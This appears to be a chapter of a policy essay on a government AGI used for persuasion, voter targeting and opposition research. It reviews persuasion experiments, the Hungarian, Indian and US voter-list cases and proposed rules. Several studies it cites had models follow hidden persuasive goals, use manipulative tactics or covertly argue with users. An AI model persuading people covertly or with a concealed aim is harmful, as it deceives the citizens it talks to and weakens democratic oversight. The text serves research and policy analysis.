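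Manipulation can also exploit weaknesses, such as fear, guilt or common errors of judgment. According to the encyclopedia, some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90 percent survive than if they hear that 10 percent die. A ministry faces a similar choice of wording when a reform leaves 90 percent of households no worse off and 10 percent worse off. It has to describe the result somehow, but this does not justify picking whichever wording test readers like best. The chatbot could give both figures.

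Bypassing reason altogether is a poor test of manipulation, though some philosophers use it. Guilt trips and nagging are manipulative, but they do not bypass reason the way people imagine subliminal advertising does. The test also covers cases where people believe what others tell them without consciously reasoning about it, as they often do when a tax office announces a filing deadline. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that such testimony is unlikely to be manipulation.

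Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. The definition has trouble with nagging, because nagging is hard to overlook. It suits chatbots quite well, because a citizen who gets a polite, factual answer from a ministry's chatbot cannot tell from the answer what the ministry instructed the chatbot to achieve.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) concludes that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice, because many conversations contain both. Even without a complete theory of the difference, a model specification could separately ban false statements, hidden aims, and appeals to fear or guilt.

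An auditor who found few manipulative tactics in the logs of a ministry's chatbot could not conclude that the chatbot had little effect. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. In one condition they told the model, Gemini 3 Pro, to use specific manipulative tactics. In another they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read information cards instead. The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success.

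### Facts persuade, but accuracy suffers

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) reports three experiments on what makes AI persuasive. The experiments ended in May 2025 and produced 76,977 responses from adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with one of 19 AI models for up to ten turns, and then rated their agreement again. In each conversation, the model argued for a fixed position on one of 707 issues. The researchers compared the ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

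The most effective instruction was to provide a lot of facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the researchers simply told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Telling the model to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than that simple instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points on average. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word written message. For one model, GPT-4o, over a third of the effect of a conversation remained a month later.

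Fact-checking showed that greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. About 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate overall. But when the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. They estimated that an AI set up for maximum persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate. A ministry that judged its chatbot only by changes in opinion could therefore make it less accurate without asking it to lie.

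The persuasion does not seem to have come from the false claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. A government with a good case could probably require accuracy and lose little persuasive power, but the requirement matters more when the case is bad. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, but they were much worse at raising it when told to give only accurate information.

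An AI system can persuade people even if nobody tells it to. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested this on conspiracy beliefs by removing the instruction to persuade while still letting the AI give relevant facts and counterarguments. Belief fell by 11.6 points, and the effect was not detectably smaller than when the AI was told to persuade. Only the version that had to argue without evidence was clearly less persuasive. This is a problem for a rule that permits information but forbids persuasion, because the information may be what persuades.

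### AI against debaters and canvassers

An AGI would add little to a government's power if a good press officer could persuade people just as well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI and humans in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. The AI's strongest opponents were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

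| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it wrote longer replies, faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. A government could limit its chatbot in the same way, and compliance would be easy to check. Each conversation would then be less persuasive, but the system could still hold a million of them at once.

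In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to a professional canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the change in opinion did not last. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the participants rated the political statements again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

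### Why a shift in a survey is not a shift in votes

Persuading people to act is different from changing their minds, and either can happen without the other. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. To sign, people had to enter a name and an email address on a separate website. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 points in the other.

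The instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A ministry could therefore campaign without changing anyone's opinion, by having its AGI urge existing supporters of the tax reform to write to their members of parliament. A test that measured only changes in opinion would miss this.

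According to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. They ran similar experiments on a Massachusetts ballot measure and around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that support in the US moved by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the change lasted for weeks. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 responses that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

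These figures measure changes on a scale among study participants. To change an election result, a message must first reach voters who are willing to engage with it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates this step from accepting the message. In a race for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, a group supporting Chris Taylor texted more than 1.1 million people and offered them an AI assistant to answer questions about her. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that only a little over 10,000 replied. On the generous assumption that the conversations changed four votes in every hundred, Taylor would have gained about 400 votes.

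Even a voter who engages may not change her vote. If her support for a tax reform rises from 20 to 30 out of 100, she still opposes it, and she may care more about schools. The effect may also fade before polling day, or a rival campaign may answer the argument. She also has to turn out to vote. *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly*, from Northeastern Global News, reports that text messages raised turnout by only 0.25 percentage points in a field experiment during the 2018 US midterms.

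The best evidence on everyday use comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a study that randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The researchers concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an open attempt at persuasion.

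Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that there is still no evidence that AI persuasion works outside studies, although every campaign can buy the technology. CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that some campaigns used AI to text voters before the 2026 midterms, sometimes to persuade them.

A government might succeed where these campaigns have struggled. People can ignore a text from a candidate, but they have to deal with the tax office, and in future many may do so through its chatbot. If the chatbot answered a question about a tax return and then offered to discuss the reform, it would have an audience that no campaign has. The result from Velez and colleagues suggests that slipping in an occasional argument would achieve little. An open conversation could achieve much more, if people stayed for it. It is too early to claim that an AGI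 could decide elections by persuasion, but a government may not face the same obstacles as the Wisconsin group.

### Technique and subject

A government could use the same kind of conversation for a vaccination drive, a tax reform and a re-election campaign. In each case the AGI would ask what the person doubts and answer with many relevant facts. Costello and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which AI models changed support for presidential candidates, addressed doubts about vaccines and reduced belief in conspiracy theories. A rule about the technique would therefore allow or prohibit all three uses together. A ban on manipulation is worth having because it protects the people the AGI talks to, but it does not protect the opposition from an honest campaign at public expense.

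The subject does not separate these uses either, since elections are largely about the government's main policies. Argyle et al. (2025) found that AI messages about political issues also moved support towards candidates who shared the messages' views. An AGI that persuaded people to support a tax reform would thus probably win the government some votes without mentioning it. But a rule against every subject that could affect votes would be far too broad, since it would forbid even vaccination as a subject as soon as a party campaigned against it.

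A useful test is what the state needs the citizen to do. A vaccination programme works only if people get vaccinated, so persuading them is part of running it. A tax works if people file and pay, whether or not they like it. If a citizen can act on her new opinion only by voting or pressuring politicians, persuading her serves the government's political position much more than its administrative work. This distinction is imperfect, because people who think a tax is unfair may be more likely to evade it, but it gives different answers for the tax reform at different stages.

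Once a tax reform is law, the AGI may explain what people owe and why parliament changed the rules. It may also try hard to persuade them to file on time or claim a new allowance. Persuading them to approve of the reform is harder to justify, because they have to pay whether or not they approve. A ministry could argue that resentment reduces compliance, but it should then have evidence of this and measure compliance rather than approval.

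While the reform is before parliament, citizens have nothing to file, so persuading them can only affect politics. Governments may still explain and defend their plans, as the German parliament's research service accepted for the 2014 pension package. But having an AGI seek out doubters and argue with each of them until they agree goes further than publishing a defence of a bill. It resembles door-to-door canvassing, which the California court in *Vargas* counted as campaigning whatever the canvassers say.

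**The opposition has promised to repeal the reform.** A citizen who comes to support the reform now has a direct reason to vote against the opposition, so if the AGI tries to win her support, it is in effect canvassing for the governing party, particularly near an election. But if the reform is already in force, people still need to know how to pay. The opposition's promise should end the state's attempts to win approval for the reform, but it should not stop the tax office from giving instructions, correcting false claims or persuading people to file.

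### Three possible rules

The rules should ban all optimised persuasion of citizens by the state. Persuasion is optimised when someone selects or trains messages for their effect on people's opinions or behaviour. In one of the 2025 experiments, for example, Hackenburg and colleagues had a model write at least 12 versions of each reply, and a second model picked the one most likely to change the participant's mind. An auditor could look for such selection in a system's design and logs without deciding which messages are partisan.

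The ban would mainly harm public health and other useful campaigns. A ministry could not test which message gets more parents to vaccinate their children, and some children would presumably go unvaccinated as a result. The ban would also achieve less than it seems to. *Just the Facts* found that the AI changed beliefs about as much without an instruction to persuade as with one. That experiment concerned conspiracy theories, where the evidence is mostly on one side, so the result may not hold for a tax reform with reasonable arguments for and against. Still, a ministry could comply with the ban and get much of the persuasive effect by supplying a well-chosen set of facts.

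One option is to ban persuasion by the AGI only on matters the parties contest. This rule would allow most vaccination drives and stop the AGI where persuasion is most likely to move votes. However, it would be difficult to decide what counts as contested. If one small party's objection were enough, a party that opposed vaccines could end a vaccination drive. If the rule counted only large parties, the government and the main opposition could agree to use the AGI to promote something that benefits both, such as more public money for established parties. The list of contested matters would also change during a campaign, sometimes because a party wanted to silence a ministry. An independent body could keep the list, but it would be making political judgments under pressure from all sides.

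One option is to allow persuasion by the AGI if it is open, accurate and gives the opposing case. This would preserve useful campaigns and let the government argue for its programme. Its value depends on what "open" means. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it on behalf of a campaign. Without any notice, opinion moved by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, it moved by 13.1 points. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal, opinion moved by 6.3 points.

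A label telling people they are talking to an AI is roughly what the EU's AI Act has required for chatbots since August 2026. It would do almost nothing here, because participants already knew that. Openness would require publishing the chatbot's instructions, as with the chatbot about the government's record.

The evidence on disclosure is mixed. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. That study covered a different subject, and people may react more strongly to learning that a chatbot has orders to hide its goal than to being told that it will try to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) supports warning people before a conversation. Disclosure probably helps, but a regulator should not count on it to halve the effect every time, and people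 may stop noticing a message they see every week.

Accuracy would need outside checks. In the 2026 contest with debaters and canvassers, whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false, so citizens cannot do the checking themselves. A system that makes dozens of claims in a conversation would also create a lot of work for human fact-checkers, so this is another job for an AI system that the government does not control.

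The requirement to give the opposing case has less evidence behind it, because most of these experiments tested one-sided arguments. The closest test is Ash, Galletta and Opocher's *BallotBot*, a chatbot that used California's official voter guide for the November 2024 ballot measures, which prints arguments for and against each measure. Voters with the chatbot answered in-depth questions better than those who used an ordinary digital version of the guide, but the researchers found no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted. This suggests that an AI can make balanced official information more useful without favouring a side. The opposition should write its own case, since a ministry would be tempted to have its AGI write a weak version.

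This third rule also has a drawback for the government. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the full notice considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A government that disclosed the aims of a vaccination drive could lose persuasive power and goodwill. That may be worth accepting, because a state that hides its aims for good causes will find it easier to hide them for others. But the chatbot still moved opinion by 6.3 points with full disclosure, and the public would be paying for that advantage.

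No single rule is adequate for request (C). Openness, accuracy and the opposing case are reasonable conditions for any official persuasion, and they are enough when the AGI encourages people to file a tax return or get a vaccine. For a bill before parliament or a reform that the opposition has promised to repeal, the ban on optimisation should also apply, and the system should not start conversations to win support. It could still explain the measure to anyone who asked, give the government's reasons and present the opposition's reply. An independent body would have to decide which measures are contested, but a mistake would do much less harm than under a complete ban, because the ministry could keep giving information either way.

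On these terms, the AGI should refuse request (C) as worded unless the reform is already law and the ministry only wants people to comply with it. The government would lose a cheap way to build support for reforms that may be unpopular but necessary, though ministers could still make the case in speeches and interviews. The request also singles out citizens who have doubts, and the AGI would have another reason to refuse if the ministry identified them by their predicted vote.

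## Voter targeting and the choice of who gets a message

Before the AGI can talk to citizens who doubt a tax reform, someone has to identify them. If the ministry does this by predicting how they will vote, it is using *voter targeting*, which means choosing whom to contact, or what to tell them, based on their predicted vote or likelihood of voting. Political parties do this routinely. Governments normally use *administrative targeting*, which means choosing whom to contact based on a fact that makes the message relevant to them. For example, a tax office writes to people who owe tax, and a ministry writes to families with children about a child benefit.

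Administrative targeting and voter targeting can produce similar lists, because families with children, for example, may happen to favour one party. They differ in why each person is included. An official doing administrative targeting could draw up the whole list without guessing how anybody votes. If she leaves out eligible families in safe districts, she can no longer explain the list without referring to how people vote.

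Targeting people by how likely they are to vote can be nonpartisan. An election commission, for example, may reasonably send reminders to people who rarely vote. But a governing party could use the same turnout predictions to find its own supporters who might not vote, so a ministry needs a stricter rule than an independent commission does.

### Digital gerrymandering

A neutrally worded message can still help one side if mostly that side's supporters receive it. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain called this "digital gerrymandering" in his 2014 New Republic article *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*. He started from an experiment on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, when Facebook showed tens of millions of users a link for finding their polling place, a button to announce that they had voted, and photos of friends who had already done so. Researchers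 compared users' names with voting records and found that these users were 0.39 percent more likely to vote than a control group. They estimated that the graphic led directly to 60,000 votes, and to 340,000 once they counted its effect on close friends.

Zittrain then imagined Facebook's head hiding the prompt from users whose "likes" suggested they opposed his favoured candidate. A reviewer who read the prompt would find nothing wrong with it. The users with the best reason to complain would never see it and might never learn that it existed.

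He thought the main protection was that angry users could switch to another service. That protection doesn't apply to a government agency such as the tax office, because citizens have no other one to use. He also advised against new laws, because American companies have a First Amendment right to choose what they show. That right should not stop a legislature from restricting its own government's mailings.

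Timing can have the same effect as leaving people out. If a registration reminder reaches one side's supporters a month before the deadline and the other side's supporters the evening before, everyone gets the same text, but many in the second group will not register in time.

### How many votes a reminder could add

Request (D) asks the AGI to remind citizens to register to vote and to choose whom to contact first. Suppose the state sends a neutral reminder to 2 million people, 70 percent of whom it predicts will favour the incumbent, and the reminder raises their turnout by 1 percentage point. That adds 20,000 votes, of which 14,000 go to the incumbent and 6,000 to the rival. The incumbent gains a net 8,000 votes. In general:

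net gain = *N* × *t* × (2*p* − 1)

Here *N* is the number of recipients, *t* is the rise in turnout and *p* is the share of recipients who favour the incumbent. If the state draws recipients at random from an evenly divided electorate, *p* is 0.5 and the expected gain is zero. One side would still gain slightly by chance, but with 20,000 extra votes the difference would rarely exceed about 300 votes.

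The calculation assumes that the predictions are correct, that the reminder works equally well on both sides' supporters, and that it raises turnout by 1 point. That rise is near the top of what large field experiments on text messages have found. *Examining Voting Spillover Effects of Text Message Reminders* (Lindgren, Nyman and Oskarsson, 2025) reports a rise of 0.3 points in a study of more than 3 million people in Sweden during the 2019 European Parliament election. *Who is Mobilized to Vote by Short Text Messages* (2024) reports a rise of about 0.9 points among Finns aged 18 to 29. In the American experiment of 2018, the rise was 0.25 points.

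| Rise in turnout | Extra votes | Incumbent's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point (assumed) | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.9 points (Finland) | 18,000 | 7,200 |
| 0.3 points (Sweden) | 6,000 | 2,400 |
| 0.25 points (United States) | 5,000 | 2,000 |

The Finnish figure is probably too high for a national election, because it comes from young voters in county elections. VoteAmerica's *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience* re-analyzed 240 American experiments and found that effects were 33 to 76 percent smaller in midterm and presidential elections, when people already hear a lot about the vote. If the same reduction applied to the Finnish result, the net gain would be roughly 1,700 to 4,800 votes. These experiments also concern reminders to vote, and a reminder to register might add fewer votes because people who register still have to turn out.

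Other findings suggest that a government could do better than the table implies. Lindgren and colleagues found that half the effect spread to other members of the household, who often share the recipient's politics. Both Nordic studies found larger effects among people who seldom vote, so a government would gain more from each message by targeting supporters who seldom vote. An AGI could also answer questions and follow up. Earlier research has generally found personal contact more effective than mail or phone calls, according to Northeastern University (2026), but it isn't clear that a conversation with an AI would work like a visit from a neighbour.

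A gain of 2,000 to 5,000 votes would change only a close result, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. The gain is also much larger than the roughly 400 votes that an AI assistant might have gained by open persuasion in the Wisconsin court race. A simple reminder sent to a well-chosen list of voters may therefore win an incumbent more votes than a persuasive chatbot that few people talk to.

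### Hungary's vaccine list

In December 2020 the Hungarian government opened a website where people could register for a Covid-19 vaccine and agree to be contacted later. Human Rights Watch's *Trapped in a Web* (2022) describes how the government used their email addresses. Of the 16 emails from 2021 that the organisation reviewed, 14 were about vaccination. In January 2022, three months before the national election, the subject changed to tax cuts, pensions and the minimum wage. On 24 February the government told recipients by email that the opposition wanted to send soldiers and weapons to Ukraine, which Human Rights Watch considers a misrepresentation. The list included about 6.5 million voters, and the opposition parties had no comparable source of data.

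The government denied any misuse in a reply dated 1 December 2022. It argued that people had agreed to be contacted when they signed up for the newsletter on the registration site, and that it had followed the rules on unsolicited texts and automated calls.

Hungarian institutions disagreed about the February email. The election commission considered it part of the government's ordinary work. On 5 March the Supreme Court partly reversed the commission's decision and found a breach of equal opportunity. Six days later the Constitutional Court annulled that ruling, holding that the public had a right to know the government's position on the war. The data protection authority found nothing unlawful, reasoning that people had consented to "subsequent contact", not only to news about vaccines.

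Human Rights Watch replied that a purpose as broad as "subsequent contact" puts no limit on how the data can be used. This is the better argument, especially because some people said they felt unable to refuse while waiting for a vaccine. The organisation interviewed only nine people whose data had been misused by campaigns, so it cannot show how common these experiences were. Nobody disputed that the government had sent the emails, though the organisation does not claim that they decided the election, which the ruling party, Fidesz, won with a two-thirds majority.

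By the definition above, the vaccine emails were not voter targeting, because the government wrote to people on the list whatever their politics. The unfair advantage came from having the list. A tax letter that February went only to families with children who had applied for a tax benefit. These were the right recipients, because a published decree had ordered the tax authority to inform them. But the letter was still unacceptable because it was partisan. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán had signed it, and it said that family benefits had fallen "during the Gyurcsány era", a reference to a former prime minister who was by then in the opposition.

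Fidesz also has its own database, known as the Kubatov list. Party canvassers reportedly go door to door and record whether each voter supports Fidesz, rejects it or is undecided. Experts suspected that government questionnaires helped update the list, but Human Rights Watch could not verify this. An AGI with access to tax, health and benefit records could probably predict which voters support the party without any canvassing.

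### India's WhatsApp messages

The Indian dispute of March 2024 was mainly about timing. India's Model Code of Conduct, which restricts what parties and governments may do during a campaign, took effect on 16 March. The day before, the information technology ministry had sent bulk WhatsApp messages containing a letter from Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The letter listed government schemes, asked for suggestions and thanked people for supporting measures such as a new sales tax, according to Scroll's *Stop sending ‘Viksit Bharat’ messages to WhatsApp users, Election Commission tells Centre*. Some foreigners in the United Arab Emirates also received it, so the ministry does not seem to have carefully selected likely voters.

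The Viksit Bharat messages kept arriving after the Model Code took effect. The ministry said it had sent them before then, but that its system and the network might have delayed some. On 21 March, the Election Commission of India ordered the ministry to make sure that no more reached citizens during the campaign and to report back (*Regarding no further delivery of Messages regarding Viksit Bharat during Model Code*, 2024).

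The commission was right to go by the date of delivery. If only the date of sending mattered, a government could have its AGI queue millions of messages the night before a restricted period began. But the order did not address opposition politician Manish Tewari's question about which database the ministry had taken his phone number from.

### American voter rolls in 2025 and 2026

Recent American disputes concern who may combine government records with voter lists. In March 2025 a political advocacy group asked two members of Elon Musk's DOGE team at the Social Security Administration to analyse state voter rolls it had acquired. Government Executive's *DOGE officials face Hatch Act referrals* (2026) reports that one of them signed an agreement to share data with the group, which wanted to overturn election results. The agency referred both staffers for possible Hatch Act violations. ABC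 News' *2 DOGE staffers at Social Security agency may have violated Hatch Act* (2026) reported that it remained unclear whether they had shared any data.

The Justice Department's own programme was much larger. It demanded complete voter rolls from 49 states and Washington, D.C., and at least 18 states complied. *Federal judge shuts down Trump DOJ's nationwide voter roll crusade* (Rivas, 2026) reports that the department passed the data to Homeland Security, which checked it against a citizenship database. Participating states agreed to remove ineligible voters within 45 days of a warning. On 9 October 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan struck down the policy. She found that no statute authorised it and that it had removed US citizens from the rolls.

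The department has asked the court to let it continue, and states may still check their own rolls. The Supreme Court has also allowed officials to use a database to review voter rolls, according to a video headline in CBS News' *Judge strikes down DOJ's policy of reviewing state voter rolls* (2026). The administration is still planning federal lists of eligible voters in each state. It told a court in December that these were "not operational" (Knutson, 2026, *Trump administration still pursuing federal voter lists for 2028 election*).

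The Justice Department said it wanted to find ineligible voters, and nothing in these accounts shows that it used the rolls to send political messages. But the plaintiffs said the data included party affiliation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Common Cause v. Department of Justice* (2026). An AGI with such a file could easily sort voters by party before deciding whom to remind.

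The AGI could also decide whose eligibility to question. Wrongly removing one supporter who would have voted loses a candidate as many votes as reminding a hundred supporters gains, if each reminder raises the chance of voting by 1 percentage point. Errors could favour one side even without partisan intent, for example if the database misclassified naturalised citizens and most of them supported the same party. A rule on who receives messages should therefore also cover who is selected for checks and warnings.

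### Rules for choosing recipients

A state could restrict its AGI in at least four ways:

- It could forbid any use of predicted votes or their close proxies, meaning facts that reveal much the same thing.
- It could forbid political contact that relies on data people gave for a public service.
- It could require ministries to publish their criteria for selecting recipients before they send anything.
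- It could have an independent body check statistically who actually received the messages.

The table shows how each would handle two versions of the reminder and the two Hungarian mailings.

| Rule | Reminder to predicted supporters | Reminder to a friendly age group | Vaccine-list emails | Tax letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No predicted votes or proxies | Forbidden | Depends on whether age is a proxy | Allowed | Allowed |
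| No service data for political contact | Unclear, as the text is neutral | Unclear, as the text is neutral | Forbidden if political | Forbidden if political |
| Published criteria | Ministry must reveal the selection | Ministry must defend the age limit | Allowed if published | Allowed |
| Statistical check | Reveals a skew | Reveals a skew but not its reason | Shows only whether the list leaned one way | Shows only whether the families leaned one way |

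#### Predicted votes and proxies

A ban on selecting recipients by their predicted vote is easy to state and would stop the most obvious abuse, but it is hard to apply because a ministry can use proxies. Suppose 60 percent of pensioners favour the incumbent and the ministry sends its reminder to 2 million of them. If the reminder raises turnout by 1 percentage point, the incumbent gains a net 4,000 votes, half the gain from using predicted votes directly, and the ministry can say that it was helping older people. District and benefit status can also serve as proxies.

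The state cannot simply ban the use of these facts as well. It needs districts to send flood warnings, ages to send pension letters, and benefit records to tell people that a payment will change. A workable rule would allow a proxy only when it determines whom the message applies to. Age would then be a proper criterion for a letter about pensions but not for a reminder to register to vote, unless the reminder was for people who had just reached voting age.

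An AGI could also learn a proxy for party support that nobody chose. If an official told it to find the people most likely to "respond well" to a government message, it might select government supporters without using a field called "party". The ban should therefore cover the goal of the selection as well as the data used.

The prohibition should also cover delivery. Human Rights Watch distinguishes between targeting, where an advertiser chooses an audience, and delivery, where a platform decides who within that audience sees the advertisement. In a ministry, the AGI might do both. Even if an official approved a fair list, the system could still contact some people earlier or more often than others.

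#### Service data

A limit on reusing service data addresses the advantage Fidesz had over its rivals. Auditors could enforce much of this limit by checking which databases the AGI had opened. Zittrain similarly recommended an automatic record whenever companies use personal data in a new way.

Limits on the use of personal data are weak when the permitted purpose is defined too broadly. Hungary's data authority accepted "subsequent contact" as a purpose. The US Justice Department argued that everyone on a state's voter roll could count as a "subject" of a fraud investigation, so that an existing system of records could hold their data. Judge Sooknanan called this reading "nonsensical". An AGI should work from a short list of specific purposes, and the ministry should not be able to widen that list by itself.

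A complete ban on reusing personal data would do harm. A tax office may know from its records that a family qualifies for a benefit it has never claimed, and telling the family is a good use of the data. The rule could allow messages about a recipient's own rights and duties, and forbid using the same address for messages about parties, candidates or the government's record.

#### Published criteria

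Publication helps the people who are left out. If a ministry announces that in the first week of March it will remind every unregistered adult to register, someone who hears nothing can complain, and so can an opposition party. Publication also makes an arbitrary choice harder to defend, because a ministry would have to explain in public why, for example, it reminded only people over 65.

The Hungarian decree shows the limits of this approach, since the criterion was public and reasonable but the letter was still partisan. An official could also ask the AGI to try thousands of combinations of age, income and region, then publish the reasonable-looking one that best matched the governing party's supporters. Reviewers would need the log of rejected criteria to detect this.

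#### Statistical checks

An independent body can check statistically for partisan targeting by comparing the people who received a message with everyone who was eligible for it. Suppose half the eligible population supports the incumbent and the body surveys a random sample of 10,000 recipients. If the ministry chose recipients at random, between 49 and 51 percent of the sample would normally support the incumbent. A figure of 70 percent would rule out chance. The same method can show whether one side's supporters received their messages later than the other's.

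The check cannot show why the skew exists. A letter about pensions may go mainly to government supporters because pensioners tend to support the government. Reviewers can partly solve this by comparing pensioners who received the letter with pensioners who did not, but they cannot do so if every pensioner received it. The check also cannot show whether the ministry chose to publicise pensions rather than student grants because pensioners were more likely to support the government.

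With complete records for 2 million recipients, the check could detect a share as small as 50.1 percent. If the messages have an effect of 1 point, a skew that small is worth about 40 votes. Reviewers should therefore decide in advance how large a skew matters, or they will accuse ministries over skews that are accidental and harmless.

A check on political balance needs some measure of people's politics, but the state should not have a file of everyone's predicted vote. The reviewing body could instead use past results from each polling district or run its own anonymous survey. Either would be less precise but much safer. The body would also need the AGI's delivery records. Human Rights Watch found that outsiders could not establish whether political advertising on platforms such as Facebook discriminated between voters, because the platforms disclosed too little.

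### Request D

The rules on published criteria and delivery records would be the most useful for request (D), and the ban on using predicted votes would be a firm limit. The AGI could compare the population register with the electoral roll, find adults who appear eligible but unregistered, and send them all the same reminder. The law should explicitly authorise this use of the register, because otherwise the reminder would rely on a loosely defined purpose like the one Hungary's data authority accepted.

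The AGI should question the request to choose "whom to contact first". Human canvassers can't reach everyone at once, but an AGI can usually send 2 million texts on the same day. If the phone network can't handle that many, the system can put the names in random order. An official who still wants a particular order should have to give a reason unrelated to how people vote, such as an earlier registration deadline in one region.

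A reminder sent to every unregistered citizen may still help one side. If 60 percent of them favour the opposition, the opposition will gain. That does not justify sending opposition supporters fewer reminders, because the state owes all eligible citizens the same chance to register. But an incumbent who expects to lose votes may prefer to send no reminders at all, and a rule about choosing recipients would not prevent that. It would be safer for the law to fix the date of the reminder and for an independent election commission to send it.

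## Opposition research and official inquiries

*Opposition research* means gathering information on a political rival to weaken them. Parties do it in every campaign, mostly from speeches, votes and court files, and voters sometimes learn something useful from it. It becomes objectionable when a government does it with public staff, or with records that citizens had to hand over. The records that would let a ministry sort millions of voters also include the tax returns and loans of individual politicians.

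A ban on collecting any information about politicians would be simple, but it would stop at least four things that governments need to do:

- *Criminal investigation* starts from evidence of an offence and ends with a charge or a closed case.
- *Vetting of nominees* checks whether someone is fit for a particular post, normally with that person's knowledge.
- *Preparing to negotiate with legislators* means finding out what they want and what they object to.
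- *Monitoring criticism* starts from a claim about the government and ends when the ministry has checked the claim and corrected any error.

An official task limits which facts are relevant. A press officer who wants to correct a false figure for hospital waiting times needs to know where the figure appeared, but not whether the critic who cited it has paid his taxes. Opposition research has no such limit, because anything that embarrasses a political rival is useful.

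### The Nixon White House

The best-documented case of a government using official inquiries for opposition research, under President Nixon, involved ordinary staff and paper files. The Senate Watergate committee took much of the evidence in 1973, and the House Judiciary Committee's *Statement of Information* (1974) compiled it for the impeachment inquiry.

In June 1971 the staff of White House adviser Charles Colson began circulating a list of political opponents. In August White House counsel John Dean wrote a memo, "Dealing with our Political Enemies", on how the administration could use the federal machinery against them, and suggested concentrating on ten people at most. Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, testified that the White House used such lists to withhold invitations and courtesies, which may be true of some lists but does not explain what Dean asked the tax authority, the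 Internal Revenue Service (IRS), to do.

On 11 September 1972, eight weeks before the election, Dean gave the IRS commissioner, Johnnie Walters, a list of people who worked for or had donated to Nixon's opponent, George McGovern, and asked the IRS to investigate them. The list had 579 names, according to Time's *More Evidence*, and Dean wanted the work done in a way that would "not cause ripples". Walters told him that investigating them would be disastrous. Treasury Secretary George Shultz told Walters to do nothing, and Walters put the list in his safe. Two weeks later Dean asked whether the IRS could investigate fifty to seventy of the people on the list, and Walters and Shultz again agreed to do nothing. Congressional staff later found no evidence that White House pressure had led the IRS to screen the returns of anyone on the list.

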